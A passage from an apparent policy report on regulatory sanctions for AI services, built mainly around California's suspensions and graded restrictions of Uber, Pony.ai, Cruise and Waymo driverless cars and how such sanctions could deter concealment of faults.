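extra penalty for concealment > penalty for the failure × (1 − chance of detection) ÷ chance of detection

| Chance of detection | How many times the failure penalty the extra penalty must exceed |
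|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

None of the laws above comes near a ratio of 19, but revoking a license could reach it. If a reported fault brings a 30-day suspension costing $833,000, the extra penalty for hiding it has to exceed about $16 million, and losing a $100 million license costs far more than that. Revocation, which regulators hesitate to impose for ordinary failures, may therefore be best used against concealment. It is also easier to defend in public in such cases, because a regulator that cannot believe a company's reports has no basis for letting it keep operating. California relied partly on this reasoning when it suspended Cruise's driverless-car permits after the company gave an incomplete account of a crash.

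Alaska Airlines generally did not discipline employees for honest errors, but it could punish them for reporting an error late or for withholding or misrepresenting details. Danish law similarly made it an offense not to report and protected those who did.

The regulator would have to prove that the company knew about the fault. A start-up with 400 unread complaints in its inbox may be hiding a fault or just badly run, and revoking its license for concealment would be harsh if it was only disorganized. The FAA's "should have known" test would cover both cases, so a regulator might use that test for fines and revoke licenses only when it can prove the company knew. Even then, managers who expect to leave within two years may hide a failure that the owners would have wanted to report.

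Repeat offenders are a harder case. The FAA denies its sanction waiver to anyone with a violation in the past five years, and Toffel and Short's results give this some support, since facilities with poor records showed no clear improvement after disclosing. But a company with no prospect of leniency has a strong reason to stay silent, and regulators most need to hear about failures at companies with poor records. Offering them a smaller reduction in sanctions would probably be better than offering none.

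### How to find out

Nearly all this evidence lacks a count of the failures that nobody reported. For chatbots, a regulator could estimate that number because the testers who pose as customers would find faults independently of what companies disclose. If the testers find 40 serious faults in a quarter and the companies had already reported 10 of them, the estimated reporting rate is 25%.

The regulator could then introduce a safe harbor for a randomly chosen half of the licensed companies while keeping the reporting duty the same for all of them. This would separate the two effects that Denmark's law combined. If the reporting rate in the protected half rose to 75% while the testers still found about 40 faults there, leniency would have made companies more honest without making them much less careful. If the testers found 80 faults instead, companies would have become careless because they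 faced little penalty for admitting faults. The regulator would also need to sort the faults by severity, since a rise in reporting made up entirely of late paperwork would repeat what Pfaff and colleagues found.

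## Driverless cars when regulators could only suspend or revoke

California has required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014, so the companies that operate them have probably faced the threat of license sanctions longer than any other companies that deploy AI. Until April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit.

The DMV's first rules covered tests with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who could take over. In April 2018 it added a permit for testing without a driver and a deployment permit that a company needed before it could charge passengers. Robotaxi companies also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates rides for hire.

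The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the 2018 rules. An applicant had to define its operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which its cars would drive. For deployment, it also had to certify that its cars could obey the rules of the road. Companies had to report crashes to the DMV during testing but not after deployment, though they reported them anyway.

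The DMV issued three kinds of permit, which partly made up for the lack of milder sanctions. It could suspend a company's driverless permits but leave in place its permit to test with a safety driver, which put a person back in the car without ending the company's work. It did this to Pony.ai and Cruise, the only two manufacturers it had acted against by June 2026, according to the Assembly's paper. At the peak, 58 companies held a permit to test with a driver.

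### Uber in California and Arizona

That count leaves out Uber, which had no permit for the DMV to suspend or revoke when the two clashed. In December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with safety drivers. Twenty other companies had testing permits, which cost $150, but Uber had not applied. It argued that its cars needed constant human supervision and therefore weren't autonomous under state law.

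A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. To return, Uber only had to apply for a permit, which it did in early 2017. By then it had trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed companies that found California too strict.

Arizona required no permit for self-driving cars with a safety driver. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The board also faulted Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight.

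Uber stopped all its self-driving tests immediately after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's Arizona tests by letter. He relied on the state's general expectation that companies would put public safety first, and he set no end date. Uber closed its Arizona operation that May and let its California permit lapse. It resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh in December, got a new California permit in 2020, and sold its self-driving business later that year.

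Arizona's order is an example of stopping a service without a license, but it is weak evidence for that approach because the cars were already off the road. California's DMV could act against a company that refused to apply only because cars need registration. Chatbots aren't registered the way cars are, so an AI licensing law would need its own power to stop unlicensed services.

### Pony.ai's two sanctions

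On October 28, 2021, a driverless test car run by Pony.ai, a Chinese start-up backed by Toyota, hit a center divider and a traffic sign while changing lanes in Fremont. The crash injured nobody and involved no other vehicle. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permit on November 19, effective immediately. According to Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021), it was unclear which aspect of the crash had prompted the suspension.

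The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, traced the crash to tiny rounding errors. These errors led the car's diagnostic software to mistake a harmless discrepancy for an error in the car's location and shut down the driving system. The car hit the divider within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code and in March 2022 agreed to recall the three affected cars. NHTSA accepted the repair and also opened an inquiry into the company's crash reporting. The agency says Pony.ai first reported the crash to it 15 days afterward.

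Pony.ai could still test with safety drivers until May 2022, when the DMV revoked that permit too. TechNode (2022) reports that an official cited "numerous" violations by the drivers, but according to The Robot Report, the DMV's concerns involved three of the company's 71 safety drivers. The revocation barred all 41 of Pony.ai's test cars from driving themselves. The 2018 rules gave the DMV no formal way to bar three drivers and let the other 68 continue.

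The Assembly's paper gets Pony.ai's history slightly wrong by calling the first sanction a revocation and the second a suspension, and by placing a partial return between them. TechNode reported that the second sanction came in May 2022, before any return. By the end of that year Pony.ai could test again, but only with a safety driver. The company has since moved its operations out of California and now works in China.

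### Cruise's voluntary fleet cut

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had run driverless cars in San Francisco since 2021 and charged for rides since June 2022. In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed it to run a paid service around the clock. Within days its cars were freezing at intersections and blocking emergency crews, and on August 17 one collided with a fire truck, injuring the passenger.

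The DMV did not want to take Cruise's whole service off the road, but its rules offered no milder sanction, so it negotiated. Cruise agreed to halve its active fleet, running at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, until the DMV had finished investigating and Cruise had taken corrective action. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) describes this as an order, but the DMV's statement in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet* uses the word "requested."

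Cruise could legally have refused to cut its fleet, but the DMV could then have suspended its permit, so the agreement fits Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The cut was a crude remedy, though, because halving a fleet roughly halves the number of crashes without fixing any fault that every car shares.

The worst crash in Cruise's history happened on October 2, the night before the DMV's director was due at the company's offices to discuss expanding the fleet.

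### The collision and the 20-foot drag

On the night of October 2, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour, threw her into the next lane and fled. A Cruise car in that lane hit her about three seconds after the Nissan did. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the second collision either.

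The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath it.

The car's software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over after a less serious side collision. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software misjudged her position and recorded a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but a map error led the software to keep looking for a place to stop. The car stopped because one of its wheels was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. According to Luu's notes on the company's investigation, the car could otherwise have gone as far as 100 feet.

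Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

### What officials saw and heard

Cruise and GM also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the utilities commission.

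At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the day's first meeting with officials. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions, but the engineer who played it was working from home with a bad internet connection.

| Time on October 3 | Officials | What Cruise showed them | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
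|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | The video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The video up to the impact, where the engineer paused it and never resumed | Nothing, though Cruise sent a full copy that afternoon |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | Nothing |
| About 12:30 p.m. | Utilities commission, by phone | Nothing; Cruise's employee remembers offering the video, and the commission's analyst denies it | Nothing |
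| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, as many as six times | Confirmed it when officials asked |

The DMV believed that the video it was shown ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered playing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably tried to play the full video and that the connection had kept the DMV from seeing the end. It called the dispute "beside the point" because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging. Two employees had heard secondhand that a colleague at the meeting was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed.

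The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 10 it asked Cruise for complete footage. Cruise first showed the DMV a nine-minute compilation without the clearest camera angles, then uploaded the 45-second video on October 13. Three days later, officials accused the company of misleading them.

Cruise's cars carried passengers throughout this time. According to Luu, the safety and engineering teams had asked on October 3 whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer had said no.

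### The order of October 24

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit on October 24, effective immediately. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit has two grounds:

1. The cars were "not safe for the public's operation", because one had moved with a pedestrian underneath it and others might do the same.
2. Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose that movement on October 3.

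California's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites separate provisions on unreasonable risk to the public and on urgent danger as grounds for suspending the driverless testing permit. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

The DMV's order suspended Cruise's permit, although the Assembly's paper says that the DMV "revoked" it. Cruise could resume once it had shown the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. The order set no time limit. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days of the request, and the suspension would stay in force meanwhile. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under the suspended permit.

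The DMV also sent Cruise eight demands to meet before the agency would consider reinstatement. Five concerned the cars and how Cruise managed their safety. The company had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, revise its procedures and training for dealing with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and analyze whether the second movement was an unreasonable risk. Two demands concerned candor. Cruise had to explain why it had not shared complete data at first and what it had changed so that it would do so in future. The last demand was for everything the company had given NHTSA.

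The utilities commission suspended Cruise's passenger permit soon afterward, the broadcaster KQED reported. Neither state agency had authority outside California, but within three days Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets to rebuild public trust. In November, the company recalled 950 driving systems and announced a software update that would have kept the car still on October 2.

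### The later penalties and GM's exit

Three more penalties followed in 2024, all for withholding information. In the first, in June, the utilities commission fined Cruise $7,500 for each of 15 days, or $112,500 in total. That was the legal maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. SFist (2024) reports that regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman an $8 million settlement.

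NHTSA's *Consent Order* followed in September. Cruise had left the dragging out of two written crash reports, even though NHTSA already had the video when the first one arrived. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly for two years on its operations, software updates and traffic violations.

In November Cruise resolved a federal criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Under the agreement, described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility and paid $500,000. Prosecutors could revive the charge if the company broke the agreement within three years.

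These fines total about $2.1 million, less than one day of the more than $1 billion a year that GM (2024) expected to save by restructuring Cruise. The suspension involved no fine but closed Cruise's California business. Fortune (2024) reports that GM had replaced nearly all of Cruise's management by the end of 2023. By then, Cruise had also cut almost a quarter of its staff.

GM announced on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. Cruise had begun to restart testing in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas by then, but it never regained its driverless permits in California. The Assembly's paper incorrectly dates the announcement to October 2024.

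It is hard to tell how much the suspension influenced GM's decision. GM blamed an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension must have made it harder for Cruise to compete, because Waymo, its main rival, kept operating in San Francisco. But Cruise was losing money anyway, and GM went on funding it for more than 13 months after the order. Mathews (2024) writes that executives had promised a return throughout that time and that the announcement came as a surprise.

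### Unsafe performance

Either ground might have been enough for a suspension, and they raise different problems.

The DMV had one event as evidence of the cars' safety. Cruise described it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million, so the crash was weak evidence of how Cruise compared with human drivers.

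The DMV learned more from the cause of the crash than from the rate. Every car in Cruise's fleet presumably ran much the same software and could have made the same mistake after a similar collision, whereas a human driver's lapse is specific to that driver. That justifies acting on a single event. It also means one update can repair the whole fleet, and Cruise reported such an update nine days after the order. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that recommends the same wrong dose to every user.

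The DMV's suspension of Cruise came too late to be a good example of emergency action. The DMV acted 22 days after the crash, the same time it had taken with Pony.ai. It had the full video by October 13, 11 days before the suspension, and could have ordered an immediate stop then if the car's behavior required one. On October 16, a DMV official was still hinting to Cruise that the agency wanted to close out the incident before considering the company's expansion plans.

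The delay suggests that the loss of trust was decisive, as Quinn Emanuel implies when it calls the suspension a self-inflicted wound. But the DMV may have needed the time to study the video and prepare a case. It had suspended Pony.ai's driverless permit over a much less serious crash without publicly accusing the company of hiding anything. Cruise might therefore have lost its permits even if it had been fully honest.

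### Misrepresentation

The DMV did not have to prove that Cruise meant to deceive. Its rule covers a manufacturer that has "misrepresented any information" related to safety, and in its order the DMV treated Cruise's silence about the dragging as misrepresentation. Prosecutors had to allege intent, and their case took more than a year to resolve. A licensing authority that waited for proof of intent would leave a company it didn't trust on the road for months. But under the lower standard, a company could lose its business over a bad internet connection and a poor briefing.

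Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It argued that Cruise was unlikely to have hidden the dragging from the DMV while giving NHTSA the full video and playing it for the city. That is a good argument against a coordinated cover-up, but it doesn't excuse Cruise's failure to tell the DMV about the dragging. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, and ten months after its report Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent. That charge concerned a written report to NHTSA rather than the DMV meeting, and companies sometimes accept such terms to avoid a trial. The two accounts therefore don't strictly contradict each other, but the second suggests that the first was generous to Cruise.

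Fear of losing its permits did not make Cruise candid, but there is little sign that the company had calculated that silence would help it. That would have been a miscalculation, because five groups of officials were asking about the same crash and some were bound to share what they learned. More than 200 employees joined the online "war room", and their leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. A paralegal prepared the written reports for NHTSA, and nobody told the paralegal to add the dragging to the second one.

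A heavier penalty for concealment deters only if someone in the company considers it. Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior safety officer or engineer approve every crash report. A licensing authority could make that a condition of the license, so that at least two people would have a personal reason to check each report.

The DMV also made the case harder to learn from by putting both grounds into one order with one set of terms, because outsiders couldn't see which problem was keeping Cruise off the road. With separate orders, the DMV could have lifted the safety suspension once tests showed that the update kept cars still after a collision. It could have dealt with the concealment through probation and an outside monitor, since no test shows that a company has become honest.

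### What three cases can prove

The Cruise case shows that a state can shut down a commercial AI service in a day and hold the hearing afterward. The order reached Cruise at 10:28 a.m., and the company said it would stop its driverless cars in San Francisco. But the service was small, and its passengers could take a Waymo or a taxi.

None of the cases shows that suspensions made the streets safer. Nobody has compared Cruise's crash rate with that of the transport its passengers used after it was suspended.

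It is equally uncertain whether the threat of losing permits deterred other companies. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 and kept its permits. It may have been more careful after seeing what happened to Cruise, or it may just have had better cars.

Uber, Pony.ai and Cruise all eventually gave up driverless cars in California, but this doesn't show that a suspension amounts to a slow revocation. Two of the three got a permit back, and companies often left without any sanction. The number of companies with a permit to test with a driver fell from a peak of 58 to 36 by June 2026, and the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers. At least 20 of those departures must therefore have had other causes, such as a lack of money.

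The August fleet cut influenced policy more than any of the suspensions did. When California rewrote its rules in 2026, it gave the DMV the power to order this kind of restriction, which had previously required Cruise's consent.

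## Driverless cars under graded restrictions

Since April 28, 2026, California's DMV has been able to shut down part of a driverless-car service and leave the rest running. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the new rules for commercial service, provides for "incremental enforcement measures" when a problem doesn't call for suspension or revocation. It names four restrictions:

- a smaller daily fleet, in all or part of the approved area
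- a smaller operational design domain, such as fewer neighborhoods, no freeways or no driving in bad weather
- shorter hours
- a test driver or another staff member in the car.

The DMV can combine these restrictions and impose others not listed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release on the rules, also mentions speed limits. A regulator can fit the restriction to the fault, which the cut to Cruise's fleet did not do. If the cars fail only in fog, for example, a ban on driving in fog removes the danger.

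Local emergency officials can also impose a small restriction. They can declare an area off limits during a fire, for example, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

### Thirty days' notice or none

The DMV normally has to give a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit, but it can act immediately on some grounds.

| | With 30 days' notice | Immediately |
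|---|---|---|
| Danger | An unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury | An "imminent hazard", judged by how the cars perform |
| Dishonesty | Incorrect or misleading information in anything submitted to the DMV | Misrepresentation of information about the driving system's safety |
| Undisclosed changes | Failure to report a change to the application within 10 business days | Use of self-driving functions that the application didn't disclose |
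| Other grounds | Lapsed insurance, unanswered requests for information, any other breach of the rules | An open federal recall of the driving system, but only for the recalled cars |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, to get one before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| While the company waits for a decision | The DMV must postpone the order if it hasn't decided by the effective date | The order stays in force |

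Both columns list dishonesty, so the DMV can often choose how fast to act. The notice column covers even honest mistakes, since incorrect information is enough to qualify. A company that corrects an old report may therefore be admitting to a ground for suspension, and the sections on sanctions include no leniency for coming forward.

"Imminent hazard" replaced "not safe for the public's operation", the ground the DMV used against Cruise. The new wording seems harder to meet because the danger must be near. The drafting is also careless in places. The clause on immediate restrictions of a commercial permit refers to the hazards of "testing", although a separate clause on immediate orders correctly covers commercial service.

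After an immediate order, the DMV still has 21 days from the company's request to hold a hearing. The company has the burden of proving that a suspension should not continue. The DMV's director, or an employee whom the director appoints, acts as the judge. The rules list the possible outcomes for suspensions and revocations but not for restrictions.

### What it takes to lift a restriction

To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the fault. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no minimum amount of testing, require no independent test and impose no waiting period.

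The rules are much more specific about entry. A company with ordinary cars must drive 50,000 test miles before it can apply for commercial service. If it later wants to add a type of road, such as freeways, it needs another 25,000 test miles, an updated safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and a fee of $3,275. A company that loses permission to use freeways because of a fault does not have to complete a set number of test miles to regain it.

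A mileage requirement would do little for a big operator, though. By the California State Assembly's figures, Waymo's cars averaged about 61,000 miles a day in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so the fleet could cover 25,000 miles before lunch. A better measure is how often the cars have met the situation that they got wrong. If a car wrongly enters 1% of the closed construction zones it meets, the chance that it handles 300 in a row correctly is about 5%:

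0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean run of 300 closures is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and a clean run of 3,000 is equally good evidence that it is below 0.1%. Fifty test cars with safety drivers, each encountering two closures a night, would reach 3,000 in a month. The calculation assumes that the test closures resemble the ones the cars will encounter later, so the DMV would also have to check that the company hadn't picked easy ones.

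### Tickets without fines

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to the company's staff. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous.

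A notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance carries no fine. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that fails to forward one to the DMV may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. A company therefore risks more by hiding a notice than by receiving one, as it should. But when an officer issues a notice during a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the company to report it, whereas an officer who issues one without a stop must send the DMV a copy. Requiring officers to send copies after traffic stops too would let officials check whether companies forward every notice.

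These notices could give the DMV a count of violations that doesn't depend on the regulator's own decisions to punish. Medical boards have no such count. But the DMV's count will depend on where police officers are, so it won't include a car that runs a red light on an empty street at 3 a.m.

When the DMV hears of an incident from another agency, the public or social media, it can also send the company a "preliminary information notice". The company must then list all incidents of the same type and supply whatever the DMV asks for, such as videos and the software version. It has a "reasonable time" to answer, or less if the DMV suspects an imminent hazard. If the company does not answer, the DMV can impose sanctions with 30 days' notice.

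### Waymo's first removal from the freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first serious trouble came in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own chronology, lists one such incident on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing them on April 20.

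Four weeks later, Waymo robotaxis also drove into highway construction zones in California. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts seven incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May, presumably May 18, the date the DMV later cited. Waymo offered three free rides after an incident in which one passenger expected to die.

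Waymo then stopped its freeway rides, but it is unclear whether the DMV required it to. Quartz (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations", but the DMV later referred to "a prior restriction". Both could be true if Waymo agreed to a DMV request, as Cruise had done in 2023. This time the DMV had three-week-old rules that allowed it to order such a restriction.

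In June Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,871 cars. The software had either missed the closure signs or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Such a recall is mainly a software update. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall record, dates the update from June 16. The Next Web wrote that a fix was still under development, so the first update may have been provisional.

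While the recall was open, the DMV had grounds to suspend the recalled cars from all roads, including city streets. Keeping them off freeways matched the fault more closely, because the recall concerned freeway construction zones.

Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on July 29, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

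### The order of November 11

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a "traffic break", in which officers hold back all the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a widely shared video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

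California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on November 11, effective immediately. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to both the commercial permit and the driverless testing permit. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV found an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

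Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel, so it can gather the evidence it needs to get the ban lifted. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the company must show its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Potter reports that the DMV had given no timetable by November 18.

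The public learned of the order only on November 17, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. By then the time to contest it had probably passed, because Waymo's five days to request a hearing would have ended on November 16 if it received the order on the day it took effect. The rules require a restricted company to notify the owners of the affected cars, which makes sense for cars that people buy but doesn't inform robotaxi passengers.

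Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas with freeway service. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Waymo as wanting to "evaluate our performance". According to Potter, this pause came days after the DMV's finding, so passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin may have ridden on freeways in that time without knowing that California considered the service an imminent hazard.

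### Whether the relapse counts against the ladder

Waymo's cars were driving into construction zones again within 99 days of its freeway rides returning. The interval was shorter in California, where the rides returned later than in Phoenix. This was no better than the record of troubled nursing homes, which typically lasted 133 days before their problems recurred.

The first restriction worked while it lasted, because a driverless car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. The mistake was ending it before the fault was fixed. If the DMV had suspended Waymo's entire service in May, the same inadequate fix might still have passed in July, and passengers would have lost their city rides in the meantime. Popa puts current surface-street trips at more than half a million a week. The relapse is therefore stronger evidence against California's loose test for lifting a restriction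 than against restrictions themselves.

A heavier sanction might still have made Waymo wait longer before returning to freeways. Suppose a company is 80% sure of its fix and could become 95% sure by testing for another month, which would cost it $2 million in freeway revenue. If a relapse would only lose it the freeways again, at a cost of $5 million, the extra month saves an expected $750,000, which is less than the lost revenue. If a relapse would lose it the whole service, at a cost of $50 million, the extra month saves an expected $7.5 million and is worth the wait.

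California's rules provide for sanctions of increasing severity but, unlike the nuclear regulator's columns, have no rule for moving a company up a level, so a second failure doesn't automatically bring a harsher sanction. The November order has roughly the same scope as the May restriction, but it is unambiguously an order, and Waymo has to satisfy the DMV before it ends. If Waymo's cars enter another closure after they return, the DMV could require a person in every car on the freeway, cut the fleet or suspend the permit. Waymo would have more reason to make sure its fix works if the DMV published which of these it would choose.

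Two things about the November order favor graded powers. The DMV acted within six days of the first incident, compared with 22 days for both Pony.ai and Cruise. It also acted before anyone was hurt, whereas both earlier suspensions followed a crash. Officials can more easily justify a quick order when it leaves most of the service running. However, the DMV already knew about the problem from May, which may explain much of the speed.

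The order may also have made some people less safe. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the miles it has driven with passengers and nobody at the wheel. If that held on freeways, and if human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, every million miles that passengers switched to human-driven cars would add 0.82 injury crashes. But the 82% figure covers all types of road, so it is weak evidence about freeways and weaker evidence about construction zones, where the people most at risk are workers who did not choose to ride in a Waymo. The DMV didn't have to compare Waymo with human drivers to find an imminent hazard.

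### Britain, Texas, China and Tesla

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has more steps than California's rules. The government authorizes a type of vehicle and holds a named company responsible for how it drives. A separate license covers companies that run journeys with nobody in charge on board. Officials can issue a compliance notice, order the company to put right the loss or inconvenience it has caused, impose a fine, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorization. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime, including for a senior manager the company must nominate, which gives a manager who expects to leave before the license is at risk a personal reason to comply.

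The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, which keeps learning from incidents separate from punishment, much as in aviation. The government has planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet say how officials will use these sanctions.

Texas had almost no control over driverless vehicles until a 2025 law created a light licensing system. Since 2026, companies have needed authorization from the state's motor vehicle department to run driverless vehicles commercially. They mostly certify their own compliance, for example that their cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas has a similar range of sanctions but requires much less evidence at the start, so its officials will know less about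 a company when something goes wrong. Waymo itself decided to pause its freeway driving in Austin.

Chinese cities also issue permits in stages, typically first for cars with a safety driver at the wheel and later for empty cars, and they can suspend a service themselves. After a system failure stranded around 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan in the spring of 2026, officials reportedly halted the service there and stopped granting new driverless permits elsewhere. Freezing everyone's permits limits a risk that several companies may share, but it gives each company less reason to be careful, since a competitor's failure can block its expansion however well its own cars drive.

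Tesla's case shows that a suspension can work without taking effect. It concerned the company's ordinary licenses to make and sell cars in California, not a driverless permit. The DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers by using names such as "Autopilot" for a system that needs a human driver's constant attention. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's proposal for a 30-day suspension but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing first. Tesla stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the company.

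Tesla had contested the accusation since 2022, so the threat evidently worked. But changing a name is easy, and anyone can check it by reading an advertisement. Waymo can't end its ban by changing its wording, and the DMV can't tell by looking at a car whether it will recognize the next closure.

### Measuring violations before and after an order

California's new reports would not show whether the freeway bans made Waymo's cars drive better. Companies must report crashes, cars that get stuck in traffic, certain system failures and total miles. A car that drives smoothly through a construction zone would probably not appear in these reports unless a police officer issued a notice or the DMV asked about it.

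The state also dropped its reports on "disengagements", the moments when a test car's self-driving mode switched off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary interventions. The change was sensible, but the replacement still leaves out violations that don't end in a crash, a stop or a malfunction.

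The simplest measure would be violations per million miles before and after each order. The DMV would need freeway miles, but the rules require only each vehicle's total miles. Suppose Waymo's cars entered construction zones seven times in 2 million freeway miles before the first restriction and three times in 3 million miles after it. The rate would have fallen from 3.5 to 1 per million, or 71%. But the three cars on US 101 entered the same closure, so this may have been one mistake rather than three. If the seven earlier cars had also followed one another into a single closure, there would be only one event in each period to compare.

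Lane closures are a better unit than miles for measuring how often driverless cars enter closed lanes. Companies have records of where their cars drove, and road agencies know when and where they planned to close lanes. Matching the two would show how many closures the cars encountered and what share they entered. If an update cut that share from 1% to 0.2%, researchers would need data on about 1,500 closures before the update and 1,500 after it to detect the change reliably.

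If incidents fall after an order, the order may still not be the cause, because the DMV acts after an unusually bad week and the next weeks would probably have been better anyway. A comparison with markets where freeway rides continued would help, but Waymo stopped those rides in every market. Waymo may also be the only company with a permit for commercial driverless service in California, so there may be no second operator to compare it with.

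When the DMV lifts the ban, it could let Waymo return to freeways in a random half of its counties and keep the ban in the other half for three months. Comparing injuries per passenger trip between the two halves, across robotaxis and other transport, would show whether the ban protected anyone. The count would have to include road workers as well as passengers, and injuries are rare enough that three months might be too short to tell. Recording how the returning cars handled every closure they met would show much sooner whether Waymo had fixed the fault.

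## Whether governments can shut off an AI service people rely on

Passengers who lost Waymo's freeway rides could still take a Waymo on city streets. A general chatbot may be harder to replace, because businesses build it into their products and people in many occupations use it. Supporters of licensing have to show that a regulator would suspend such a service, while critics of government discretion worry that officials would do so unfairly. Since 2023 several governments have stopped general AI services, though none did so under a licensing law. Their orders give some evidence on both points.

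### Italy's order against ChatGPT

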